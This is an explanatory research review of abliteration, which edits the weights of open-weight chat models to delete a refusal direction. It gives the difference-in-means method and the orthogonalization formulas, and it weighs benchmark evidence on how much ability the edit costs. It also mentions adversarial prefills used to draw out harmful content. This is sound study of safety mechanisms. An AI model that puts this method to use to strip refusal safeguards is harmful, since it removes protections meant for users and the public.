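# What removing refusal costs a language model in ability and coherence

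## How is refusal removed, and how would damage to the model show?

Abliteration is the common name for removing refusal from a chat model by editing its weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine what it computes. The edit requires access to the weights and a few hundred example requests, but no further training. It therefore works on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Many people have published models edited this way since 2024. They usually want the original model without its refusals, but the edit may not give them that, because it changes weight matrices that the model also uses for arithmetic, recalling facts and forming sentences.

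A chat model begins as a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. Its developers then fine-tune it on dialogues so that it follows instructions and refuses requests they consider harmful. Software wraps each request in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and where the answer should start.

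The transformer, the network design behind most chat models, keeps a vector of up to several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, for every token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer then adds to it twice, once through an attention step that brings in information from earlier positions and once through a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the value of the vector at a given layer and position.

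In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal in these vectors. They ran 13 chat models, of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They then averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, a technique called difference-in-means. This gives one candidate vector for each layer and each template marker after the instruction. For each model, they kept the candidate whose removal reduced refusal most, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless ones. The refusal direction, r, is the chosen vector scaled to length one. Deleting it sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models.

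### Deleting a direction

Directional ablation sets the component of an activation x along r to zero:

x′ = x − r rᵀx

Here rᵀx is a number that measures how far x extends along r. Multiplying r by that number gives the part of x that lies along r, and the subtraction removes that part. The part of x at right angles to r doesn't change. Arditi and colleagues apply the operation at every layer and token position, so the model can never represent the direction.

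Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers, and the average activation was (5, 5, 3) on harmful requests and (2, 1, 3) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The harmful average extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 units along r, and subtracting 7r = (4.2, 5.6, 0) leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3). The harmless average extends 2 units along r, and subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0) leaves the same result. Individual requests still differ in other directions, but later layers can no longer use this difference to determine whether the model refuses.

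Ablation in this form runs while the model runs. Weight orthogonalization gets the same effect once and for all, by changing each matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream:

W′ = W − r rᵀW

Each column of W is a vector that the layer can add to the stream, in an amount that depends on the input. The edit applies the same subtraction as before to every column, so that no column has a component along r.

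Ablating the stream and editing the weights are equivalent because the stream is a running sum. If neither the stream before a layer nor the layer's contribution has a component along r, their sum has none either, so there is nothing to ablate. Arditi and colleagues also edit the embedding matrix, so the stream starts with no component along r and gains none at any layer. In the toy case, if the stream is (0.8, −0.6, 3) and a layer adds (1, 2, 0), ablating afterwards subtracts 2.2r from (1.8, 1.4, 3), which gives (0.48, −0.36, 3). Editing the weights first changes the layer's contribution to (−0.32, 0.24, 0), and adding that to the stream gives the same result.

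The proof holds only if the layer's output reaches the stream unaltered, which isn't the case in some newer designs. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, points out that Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 normalise each module's output and rescale it, coordinate by coordinate, before adding it to the stream. If the toy model doubled its second coordinate at that stage, the cleaned contribution (−0.32, 0.24, 0) would arrive as (−0.32, 0.48, 0), which has a component of 0.19 along r, so part of the deleted direction would return. The edit is therefore incomplete on these models, and a small loss of ability may only mean that the edit did less. Many practical edits also leave the embedding matrix alone or change the formula in other ways.

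### Why harmless prompts are affected

Neither formula depends on what the prompt is about, so the deletion applies to every token of a recipe, a proof or a poem as well as a bomb request. In the toy example, the harmless average lost 2 units out of a total length of 3.7. Young points out that in real models, too, the refusal direction carries part of the harmless average, so deleting the direction also deletes that part.

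How much this matters depends on what else the model keeps along r, and there is little evidence about this. Arditi and colleagues say it remains unclear what their directions mean. They use "refusal" to name what the direction does, but it could equally represent harm or danger. They also checked four base models, which do not refuse, and found that these already express the direction strongly on harmful requests and weakly on harmless ones. If safety training reused a distinction the model had learned from ordinary text, ablation removes some of that earlier learning along with the refusals. The ablated model might then judge a medical or legal question a little differently, even one the original model would never have refused.

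Ablating the refusal direction r should do little damage, because r is only one direction in a space with many dimensions, often thousands. Most of what a model computes when it handles a sum or a date should be nearly perpendicular to r. But a language model feeds each token it produces back in as input, and the ablation applies at every token. A shift too small to change the first word can still change the fortieth, and the rest of the answer then follows from the changed word. Whether a test detects damage therefore depends a good deal on what it measures.

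### The measures

Three of the six usual measures are benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and the other three compare probabilities. Arditi and colleagues used several of these measures. They consider every one of their coherence metrics flawed in some way, and the flaws differ between metrics.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 academic subjects. The usual scoring compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, so the model writes at most a letter. A model that could no longer write a coherent paragraph might still do well. Guessing also hides some of the lost knowledge. With four options, a guess is right about one time in four, so a model that had forgotten 4% of the answers would lose only about 3 percentage points (pp).

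The GSM8K test set has 1,319 school math word problems, each of which takes several steps of arithmetic. The model writes out a solution, and a mistake in an early step usually makes the final answer wrong. For this reason, Young (2025) expects the benchmark to be especially sensitive to editing (*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, an earlier study by the same researcher). Only the final number is scored, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number passes. Under strict matching, a correct solution in an unexpected format fails. A lower score can therefore mean that the model is worse at arithmetic or that it no longer puts its answer where the scoring program looks for it, and reading some of the failed answers shows which.

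TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions when a question invites them. Its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics on which chat models refuse or lecture. An edit aimed at refusal can change how the model answers such questions without changing what it knows, and the score alone does not distinguish a change in behavior from a change in knowledge.

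Arditi and colleagues ran all three benchmarks without the chat template, following a public leaderboard, because they wanted relative changes and not absolute scores. That is reasonable for comparing an original model with its edited copy. But it means the benchmarks tested the models outside the format in which people use them, and without the template markers whose activations supply the refusal direction.

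Cross-entropy loss can be measured without test questions. The tester gives the model a text and records, at each token, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of these values over the text, measured in nats, and lower is better. The unedited Llama 3 8B model has a loss of 2.35 on The Pile, a large collection of scraped text, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 10% for the correct next token. On answers the model wrote itself, the loss is 0.20, which corresponds to about 82%.

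The damage that loss can reveal depends on the text used to measure it. Arditi and colleagues used three kinds: The Pile, a set of instructions with ready-made answers called Alpaca, and each original model's own answers to 100 Alpaca instructions. They added the last because some chat models predict unfamiliar text badly even before the edit. The unedited Gemma 7B has a loss of 5.98 on The Pile, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about a quarter of one per cent. Its predictions on that text are already so poor that the edit can do little further damage to them. Loss is also averaged over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, so a model that fails badly at a few decisive ones, such as a digit in a sum, can show almost no change.

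First-token KL divergence compares the original and the edited model at one point, the first token of the answer. With P for the original's probabilities and Q for the edited model's, the Kullback–Leibler formula is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

where the sum runs over all possible tokens i. The tester averages the result over a set of harmless prompts, 100 in both of Young's studies. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. In the 2025 study Young reads values below 0.1 as excellent preservation and values above 1.0 as a significant shift.

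Suppose the original model opens its answer with "Sure" 60% of the time, "Here" 30% and something else 10%. If the edited model opens with "Sure" 40% of the time and "Here" 50%, its most common opening has changed, but the divergence is only 0.09. The change is also quite harmless, since either word can lead into the same good answer. However, the measure covers only the first word. After the edit, a solution to a mathematics problem may still begin with "To" but go wrong in its third line.

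Low KL values can also partly reflect how the edit was selected. Arditi and colleagues discarded any candidate direction whose removal produced a KL divergence of 0.1 or more on harmless prompts, and in the 2026 study Young selected edited models under a cap of the same size. A low value after such a selection is not independent evidence that the model is unharmed.

Teacher-forced divergence extends the comparison to whole answers. The original model first answers a set of harmless prompts. The edited model then reads those answers token by token and reports what probability it would have given to each. "Teacher-forced" means that it continues from the original's text at every step and never from its own. The divergence is the average loss of log-probability per token:

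average of [log P(token) − log Q(token)]

Teacher-forced divergence is the edited model's cross-entropy loss on the original model's answers minus the original's loss on them, so it can be calculated from those two losses. Llama 3 8B's loss rises from 0.195 to 0.213 nats after ablation, a divergence of 0.018. In the 2026 study, Young measured divergence on 350 harmless prompts not used to make the edits and found values from 0.004 to 0.279 across 42 edited models. An edited model at 0.004 gives each token almost the same probability as the original, while one at 0.279 gives a typical token about three quarters of the original probability, a reduction that compounds over a long answer.

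Because the text always comes from the original model, the edited model never has to continue from its own mistakes. The measure would therefore hardly detect a tendency to fall into loops or drift off the subject after a page. It also counts any departure from the original as a loss, including a switch to equally good wording, so a greater distance from the original does not necessarily mean more damage.

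Still, the evidence so far favours teacher-forced divergence over the first-token measure. Young compared both with the change in average score on five ability benchmarks across 56 edited models. First-token KL divergence showed no relation to that change (rank correlation −0.03, 95% interval −0.29 to +0.24). Teacher-forced divergence showed a moderate negative correlation (−0.48, 95% interval −0.66 to −0.24), meaning that models further from their originals had generally lost more ability. The comparison is a little unfair to the first-token measure, because the cap kept its values in a narrow band, which weakens any correlation. But the two largest losses of ability occurred in models that had passed the cap, so it is a weak safeguard.

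### Reading a score change

An edited model scores 68% on GSM8K where the original scored 70%. Is that damage? A benchmark is a sample of questions, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool and asks how far the observed score is likely to lie from the score on the whole pool. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

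SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

With p = 0.70 and n = 1,319, the standard error is 1.3 pp. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so a score of 70% has an interval of roughly 67.5% to 72.5%. The software that Young used in 2025 reported standard errors of 1.23 to 1.38 pp on GSM8K, in line with the formula, and of 0.38 to 0.40 pp on MMLU, which has many more questions.

When two models are scored independently, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of the squares of their individual uncertainties. For two scores near 70% on GSM8K, that is 1.8 pp, and the difference must be 1.96 times as large, about 3.5 pp or 46 questions, to be significant at the 95% level. On MMLU, a difference of about 1.1 pp is enough. The drop from 70 to 68% on GSM8K is therefore too small to establish damage by this test, but it doesn't rule damage out. Arditi and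 colleagues report that nearly all their edited models' scores, except on TruthfulQA, fell within the 99% interval around the original model's score. At 70% on GSM8K, that interval extends 3.3 pp in either direction, so a real loss of 3 pp would fit inside it.

Because the original and the edited model answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is more precise than comparing their overall scores, and it requires no extra testing. Suppose the original gets 923 of the 1,319 right. The edited model fails 60 of these and solves 30 that the original had missed, a net loss of 30 questions or 2.3 pp. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of 1.8 pp and could be noise. The paired comparison uses only the 90 questions where the result changed, since the other 1,229 don't help show which model is better. Among those 90, losses outnumber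 gains two to one, and a fair coin would produce a split that lopsided only about once in 500 tries. The standard error of the paired difference is 0.7 pp, and the 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.9 to 3.7 pp.

The gain in sensitivity comes from the difficulty of the questions. Much of the uncertainty in a single score is luck in the draw, a few more hard problems or a few less, and this luck hits both models alike. Subtracting question by question cancels it. Miller gives the general formula, with ρ for the correlation between the two models' scores across questions:

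SE(A − B) = √[SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ SE(A) SE(B)]

When ρ is zero, this is the same as the independent comparison. Even unrelated models tend to get the same questions wrong, so ρ is usually positive, and it should be higher for an edited model because it is nearly a copy of its original. In the example above, ρ is 0.84, which cuts the standard error by more than half.

Researchers can use the same arithmetic to work out in advance how small a loss a benchmark can detect. A test at the 95% level has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 2.8 standard errors. On GSM8K, that is 5 pp when the models are scored independently and 2 pp in a paired comparison where about 7% of the answers change. Smaller benchmarks are less sensitive. HumanEval, a programming test that Young included in 2026, has 164 problems, and Young treats differences of 1 to 2 pp on that study's benchmarks as noise. A paired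 test also requires the answers to individual questions. When a paper reports only averages, readers have to use the 3.5 pp threshold, and many of the reported changes fall below it.

Even a correct standard error can make a result look too certain when a study makes many comparisons. Ten edited models on five benchmarks make fifty tests, and if no model had lost anything, two or three tests would still show a statistically significant difference at the 95% level by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluation statistics, corrects for this across all the comparisons in a study, not only the ones a researcher chooses to report. Conversely, a drop too small to be significant in one model becomes convincing if it recurs in a dozen. Reported standard errors may also be wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing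 that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to a GSM8K score, a reported standard error of 1.3 pp should be 2 to 3 pp.

The standard error reflects which questions were sampled, but not how much the result would vary if the edit were made again. Automated tools search through many possible edits from random starting points, so a second search can produce a different model. In the 2026 study, Young repeated ten of the searches with a new random seed. Residual refusal, the share of harmful requests that the edited model still refused, changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and in one case by 25.2. Ability scores may vary less, but a single edited model is still only one sample of what the method can produce. A statistically significant loss also does not show that the loss is related to refusal, because any change to a network will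 flip some borderline answers. A random-direction control tests this by applying the same ablation to a randomly chosen direction. If that reduces ability as much, the loss comes from editing the network at all rather than from ablating r in particular.

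## How much knowledge and general ability is lost?

Most chat models keep nearly all of their measurable knowledge after abliteration. Scores on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, usually change by less than one percentage point, which is hard to tell from noise for a single model. A few models lose clearly more, and some lose an ability that a knowledge test doesn't cover, such as writing code.

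### Multiple-choice tests

Arditi and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2024. They scored each of their 13 models before and after weight orthogonalization on MMLU and three other multiple-choice tests of general ability. ARC contains grade-school science questions. In WinoGrande, the model must use common sense to choose which of two words fills a gap in a sentence. In TinyHellaSwag, a 400-question sample of a larger test, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The table shows eight of the models from smallest to largest, with changes in percentage points. The Qwen models are the first generation, from 2023.

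| Model | MMLU before the edit (%) | MMLU change | ARC change | WinoGrande change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 36.9 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.5 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 | −2.0 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.8 | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 65.9 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 | −1.4 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
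| Average of all 13 models | 60.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Arditi and colleagues report an average loss of less than 1%, excluding TruthfulQA, and regard most of the individual differences as noise. They name two exceptions, Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, which lost 2.0 and 1.4 percentage points on MMLU. These losses are probably real, because a difference of about 1.1 points on MMLU is significant even if the scores before and after removal are treated as independent. The researchers also count Yi 34B's drop of 1.3 points on WinoGrande as a loss, but it could easily be chance, because that test has only 1,267 questions and a single score has a standard error of 1.1 points.

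Correcting for lucky guesses makes the MMLU losses larger. If a model either can answer a question or picks one of the four options at random, Qwen 7B could answer 42.4% of the questions without guessing before the edit (a score of 56.8%) and 39.7% after it. It lost about one in sixteen of the answers it could originally give without guessing, and Yi 34B lost about one in thirty-six. Gemma 2B's result is weak reassurance because the model had little ability to lose. Its original score of 36.9% corresponds to answering only about 16% of the questions without guessing.

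MMLU scores fall by an average of 0.5 pp across the 13 models, a loss too small to see in most of them individually. The 95% interval for the average change is −0.9 to −0.1 pp if one treats the models as a sample of chat models in general. Qwen 7B and Yi 34B account for more than half of the loss, and the other eleven models average −0.2 pp. The average changes on ARC and WinoGrande are also slightly negative, but their intervals include zero. TinyHellaSwag shows an average change of 0.0 pp, with individual models ranging from −2.5 to +3.2 pp, as one would expect from 400 questions. The original Llama 2 13B scores 6.1 pp higher on MMLU than the original Llama 2 7B, so the average MMLU loss from the edit is about a twelfth of the difference between those two sizes.

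Other measurements by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the larger losses are real. Yi 34B had the highest teacher-forced divergence of the 13 edited models, and Qwen 7B had the third highest. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between this divergence and the change in MMLU is −0.57, compared with −0.10 for first-token KL divergence. Thirteen models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but Young later found the same pattern in a separate set of edited models.

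### Comparison with a random direction

Arditi and colleagues ran no random-direction control on these benchmarks. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) later ran one for *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, which studies whether a model can recognise that someone else wrote the opening words of its previous answer. They orthogonalized six models against their refusal directions and, separately, against random directions. They then gave each version 1,000 MMLU questions to check that the edits had left general ability intact.

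| Model | Original (%) | Change after removing the refusal direction (pp) | Change after removing a random direction (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

The only sizeable change is the drop of 2.1 pp in Qwen3 32B. A score of 74.7% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.747 × 0.253 / 1,000), or 1.4 pp. If the two scores are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.0 pp, and a drop would have to reach 3.9 pp, about twice the one observed, to be statistically significant.

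A paired comparison could still show that Qwen3 32B's drop is statistically significant. The edited model answered a net 21 fewer of the 1,000 questions correctly. That loss would be significant at the 95% level if the edit changed the result on fewer than about 115 questions. But comparing six models gives six chances of finding a large drop, and a test that allows for this would require fewer than about 63 changed results. The average scores don't show how many results changed. Since the random direction didn't change Qwen3 32B's score, a real loss would have to come from the refusal direction in particular.

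Across all six models, removing the refusal direction changed MMLU scores by an average of −0.1 pp (95% interval −1.2 to +1.0), which is compatible with both no loss and the half-point loss in the 2024 models. The scoring was also rough, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed each model four tokens and took the first letter from A to D as its answer. The original Qwen3 14B scored lower than the smaller Qwen3 8B, which suggests that this rule missed some correct answers.

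Removing a random direction is also a lenient comparison. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any given vector by only about 1/√5,000, or 1.4% of the vector's length. Activations are known to vary a good deal along the refusal direction, r, so removing it usually takes more out of the residual stream. The control therefore shows that editing the matrices does little harm to MMLU scores in itself, but not how much harm to expect from removing another direction that accounts for as much of the activations as r.

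The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that MMLU detects every change. Nguyen and colleagues asked the models whether they had meant their previous answer. The original Qwen3 14B answered yes for 84% of the answers it had written freely, but for only 42% of those whose opening words the researchers had supplied to draw out harmful content. After the researchers removed a random direction, the figures were 85% and 88%. The model's replies no longer distinguished the two cases, yet its MMLU score had changed by 0.6 percentage points. It is surprising that removing a random direction can have this effect, and a small change may be enough to flip the answers to such a question.

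Removing refusal from Gemma 3 12B barely changed its MMLU score, which went from 71.2% to 71.3%, but other behaviour changed more. The model claimed 37.5% of its free answers as its own before the edit and 17.8% after. The researchers found no direction that met their limits on KL divergence, and they concluded that the edit they used removed a substantial amount of ordinary behaviour along with refusal.

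### Newer models, instructions and code

Multiple-choice tests ask for a single letter, whereas most people use chat models to write something longer. In the 2026 study, Young tested longer answers, in the models' normal chat format and on more recent releases. The study covers five pairs, each with an older and a newer model from the same developer:

| Older model | Released | Newer model | Released |
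|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 22B | September 2024 | Mistral Small 3.2 24B | June 2025 |
| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | Olmo 3.1 32B | December 2025 |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | Qwen3.5 4B | February 2026 |

The newer model came out 9 to 23 months after the older one. Young mainly asked whether refusal had become harder to remove in the meantime, and the ability tests were secondary.

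Young edited each of the eight larger models in four ways. Three of these remove one or more refusal directions. The fourth, arbitrary-rank ablation, instead adjusts each targeted matrix so that its outputs on harmful requests resemble its outputs on harmless ones. Young edited the two small models in these four ways and one more, making 42 edited models in all.

Young then tested each model on five benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. IFEval measures how well the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and Young counted a response as correct only if it followed all of them. In HumanEval and MBPP, the model writes short programs, which the scoring software runs. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems.

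Young averaged the five changes for each edited model, weighting the tests equally. The averages range from −4.2 to +0.9 pp, and Young describes the loss as small for most models. The table gives the results for each test. Its third column shows the smallest difference that would be statistically significant for a model scoring around 70%, assuming the scores before and after the edit are independent.

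| Test | Questions | Smallest significant difference (pp) | Changes of more than 8 pp among the 42 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 1,000 | 4.0 | none |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 500 | 5.7 | none |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 541 | 5.5 | none |
| HumanEval (code) | 164 | 9.9 | none |
| MBPP (code) | 500 | 5.7 | −13.2 (OLMo 2 32B) and −8.4 (Gemma 4 31B) |

No model lost more than 8 percentage points on knowledge or instruction following. But a loss of 5 points would still matter to a user, and the IFEval sample is too small to detect a loss that small reliably without a paired comparison.

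Of the two large losses on MBPP, the one in OLMo 2 32B is less likely to be due to chance. Its score fell by 13.2 pp after arbitrary-rank ablation, which is equal to 66 of the 500 problems and 4.6 standard errors. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large, even across 210 comparisons (42 models on five tests). Gemma 4 31B's score fell by 8.4 pp, or 2.9 standard errors, after an edit that removed several directions. Chance alone would produce, on average, nearly one difference of that size in 210 comparisons.

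Small losses are also less reassuring when the edited model still refuses often, since the edit may have barely changed it. According to the automatic judge that Young used, ten of the 42 edited models still refused more than half of the harmful test requests, and only eleven refused fewer than 10%. One version of Gemma 4 31B refused slightly more than its original did. An edit can also damage a model while leaving much of its refusal in place. The Gemma 4 31B version that lost 8.4 pp on MBPP still refused 68% of the requests.

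Young ran the same tests on eight edited models that other people had published, which give better evidence on whether thorough removal must reduce ability. Four of them refused less than the best of Young's own edits to the same originals, and two of those four refused only about 1% of harmful requests. All four had average ability scores within 1 percentage point of their originals. Near-complete removal of refusal is thus possible without a large loss on these benchmarks. But people presumably publish their more successful attempts, so the four models don't show how much ability a typical edit removes.

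The study has several weaknesses as a measurement of ability. Young worked alone and did not register the analysis in advance. Young repeated the automated search only on small models, so each edit of a larger model comes from a single search. Young also switched off reasoning mode, in which some newer models write out their working at length before they answer. Qwen3.8 27B and Qwen3.5 4B use this mode by default. Small shifts in probability can accumulate more over a longer answer, so people who leave reasoning on may see larger losses than Young measured.

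Some apparent damage comes from errors in saving the edited model rather than from the edit. When Young first rechecked the saved copies of the edited Gemma 2 27B, their first-token KL divergence from the original was between 0.40 and 0.49, several times the permitted limit of 0.1. The software that saved them had dropped a configuration setting, so the copies no longer capped attention scores. Restoring the setting, with the weights unchanged, reduced the divergence to between 0.07 and 0.11. The ability tests were not affected because they ran on other software that applied the cap correctly. But a user who loads a file with this error may wrongly blame abliteration.

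### What an average hides

The main problem with averaging over tests is that it can hide a large loss on one of them, as it does for OLMo 2 32B. The model's loss of 13.2 pp on MBPP lowers its five-test average by only 2.6 pp. No model's average fell by more than 4.2 pp, so OLMo's scores on the other four tests fell by at most about 2 pp on average. Someone using the model for general questions might never notice the edit, but a programmer would find that about one task in eight had gone from solved to unsolved.

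Equal weighting also means that the smallest test adds the most noise. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and for a model that scores about 70% on every test, it contributes nearly half of the sampling variance in the five-test average. Under the same assumption of independent scores, the average has to change by about 2.9 pp to be significant. The lowest value, −4.2 pp, passes this threshold, but chance alone would produce a change at least that large in at least one of 42 models about one time in six. The averages tend to be lower for models with a higher teacher-forced divergence, so they are not all noise, but they are too imprecise to identify which of the moderately affected models were damaged.

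A test's overall score can also obscure a loss in a few subjects. If a model lost 10 pp in three of MMLU's 57 subjects and none elsewhere, its overall score would fall by only about 0.5 pp, assuming equally sized subjects. Removing refusal could realistically cause this kind of loss, because a few MMLU subjects, such as virology and computer security, are close to topics that chat models are trained to treat with caution.

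An edited model's test score could also stay the same because fewer refusals offset a small loss of knowledge. Young found that 41 of the 42 edited models refused significantly fewer harmless requests than their originals. An original model scores zero on any test question it refuses, so the edited model can gain points by answering those questions correctly. Such refusals should be rare in school mathematics and more common in questions about medicine or security.

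Averages over models hide rare severe losses. The 42 models exclude four that Young made with a corrected edit for designs that rescale each module's output. One of those four, a version of Gemma 4 31B, lost an average of 21.4 percentage points.

### Does model size predict the loss?

Among the 13 models tested by Arditi and colleagues, size had almost no correlation with the change in MMLU (rank correlation 0.06). Larger models might be expected to lose less, because a single direction is a smaller part of a residual stream with more dimensions. The seven models with up to 8 billion parameters did lose more on average than the six larger ones, 0.6 pp against 0.3 pp, but most of that gap is due to Qwen 7B. Without it, the smaller models lost an average of 0.4 pp.

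In the first-generation Qwen models, the change in MMLU score did not follow model size. It was −0.1 pp at 1.8 billion parameters, −2.0 at 7 billion, +0.2 at 14 billion and −0.7 at 72 billion. In the newer studies, the most visible losses were in large models. The one notable drop that Nguyen and colleagues measured was in the largest of their six models. The two big losses on MBPP were in models with 31 and 32 billion parameters, while the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models in the same study had no change above 8 pp on any test. Release date doesn't predict the losses any better, since one of the two MBPP losses was in an older release and the other in a newer one.

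None of the three studies edited a model with more than 72 billion parameters, and Arditi and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for larger models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are several times that size, so their developers and users have little evidence of how removing refusal would affect ability.

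## Does multi-step reasoning suffer more than knowledge?

A few edited models have lost far more in multi-step mathematics than in knowledge. One lost 18.8 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but only 1.6 on MMLU, a knowledge test. Most show no such gap on school math. Losses are more common on harder problems and in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, but those measurements are less precise.

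### How errors accumulate

An edit has more chances to change the result in a written solution than on a test that scores a single letter, because it can cause an error at any step and later steps build on earlier ones. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 30 pencils. A model that calculates 12 × 8 as 86 and then subtracts correctly will answer 56 instead of 66.

If each step of a k-step solution is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, the whole solution is right with probability pᵏ. The table shows the effect of an edit that lowers p from 98% to 97%.

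| Steps | Solved before the edit (%) | Solved after the edit (%) | Loss (pp) | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 90.4 | 85.9 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 66.8 | 54.4 | 12.4 | 19 |
| 50 | 36.4 | 21.8 | 14.6 | 40 |
| 100 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 8.5 | 64 |

The loss as a share of the original score grows with every step. The loss in percentage points eventually shrinks, because a model that rarely completes 100 steps correctly has few correct answers to lose. The loss in points is also small when the steps are very easy. For example, a fall in p from 99.9% to 99.8% lowers the score by only half a point over five steps. Accumulated errors are therefore easiest to see on a benchmark where the original model scores in the middle range.

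Real solutions don't follow the formula exactly, since some steps are harder than others and a model can correct its own mistakes. Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of steps but corrects 80% of them. That leaves uncorrected errors in 0.4% of steps, and the model solves 82% of 50-step problems. If an edit raises the error rate to 3% but doesn't change the share of errors corrected, the model still solves 74%. If the edit also lowers that share to 70%, the model solves 64%. Long reasoning could therefore make a model more robust or more fragile, depending on whether the edit impairs its ability to correct errors.

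### Losses on school mathematics

In the 2025 study, Young tried four abliteration tools on 16 chat models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. Young reports benchmark scores from before and after the edit for three of the models, using three of the tools. One of these tools searches automatically through many possible edits, while the other two (A and B below) make the edit in a single pass. Young gives no benchmark scores for the fourth tool, which worked on only five models. HellaSwag is the full version of the test of plausible continuations that Arditi and colleagues sampled in 2024.

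| Model | Version | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) | GSM8K (%) | GSM8K change (pp) | Size of change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | Original | 49.44 | 77.84 | 44.58 | | |
| | Automated search | 48.95 | 77.62 | 40.11 | −4.47 | 2.3 |
| | Single pass A | 49.05 | 77.99 | 43.59 | −0.99 | 0.5 |
| | Single pass B | 49.43 | 77.69 | 44.35 | −0.23 | 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 59.74 | 83.28 | 48.52 | | |
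| | Automated search | 59.46 | 83.36 | 48.37 | −0.15 | 0.1 |
| | Single pass A | 58.98 | 83.12 | 47.61 | −0.91 | 0.5 |
| | Single pass B | 59.42 | 83.35 | 48.29 | −0.23 | 0.1 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | Original | 68.02 | 78.62 | 70.89 | | |
| | Automated search | 66.46 | 77.08 | 52.08 | −18.81 | 10.1 |
| | Single pass A | 67.33 | 77.87 | 72.40 | +1.51 | 0.9 |
| | Single pass B | 67.99 | 78.46 | 70.51 | −0.38 | 0.2 |

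The last column shows each change divided by the standard error of the difference, assuming the two scores are independent. Seven of the nine changes are smaller than one standard error. Yi's loss is too large to be sampling noise. The edited model solved 248 fewer of the 1,319 problems, a loss with a 95% interval of 15.2 to 22.5 pp.

DeepSeek's fall from 44.58% to 40.11% is less certain. The difference is 59 problems, with an interval of 0.7 to 8.2 pp, and chance alone would produce one that large about once in fifty tries. But the table contains nine such comparisons, and correcting for that would require a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. A paired comparison would meet this stricter standard if the edit changed fewer than about a third of the individual results. That is likely because the edited model is so close to its original, so the loss is probably real.

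Yi's knowledge suffered too, though much less. Under the automated search it lost 1.6 pp on MMLU and 1.5 pp on HellaSwag, each more than 2.5 standard errors. After a correction for lucky guesses, the model lost about 3.6% of the MMLU answers it had known, compared with more than a quarter of the GSM8K problems it had solved. Errors accumulating over the steps of a solution could explain much of this gap. If the edit had also made each step 3.6% less reliable, problems would need about eight steps to produce the whole fall on GSM8K. Most GSM8K problems are shorter, so the edit probably harmed each step somewhat more than it harmed recall.

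Some of Yi's loss may come from the format of its answers, since Young scored GSM8K by strict matching and didn't separate format errors from wrong arithmetic. Each score also comes from one edit and one run, on a copy of the model that Young had compressed to 8-bit precision to save memory.

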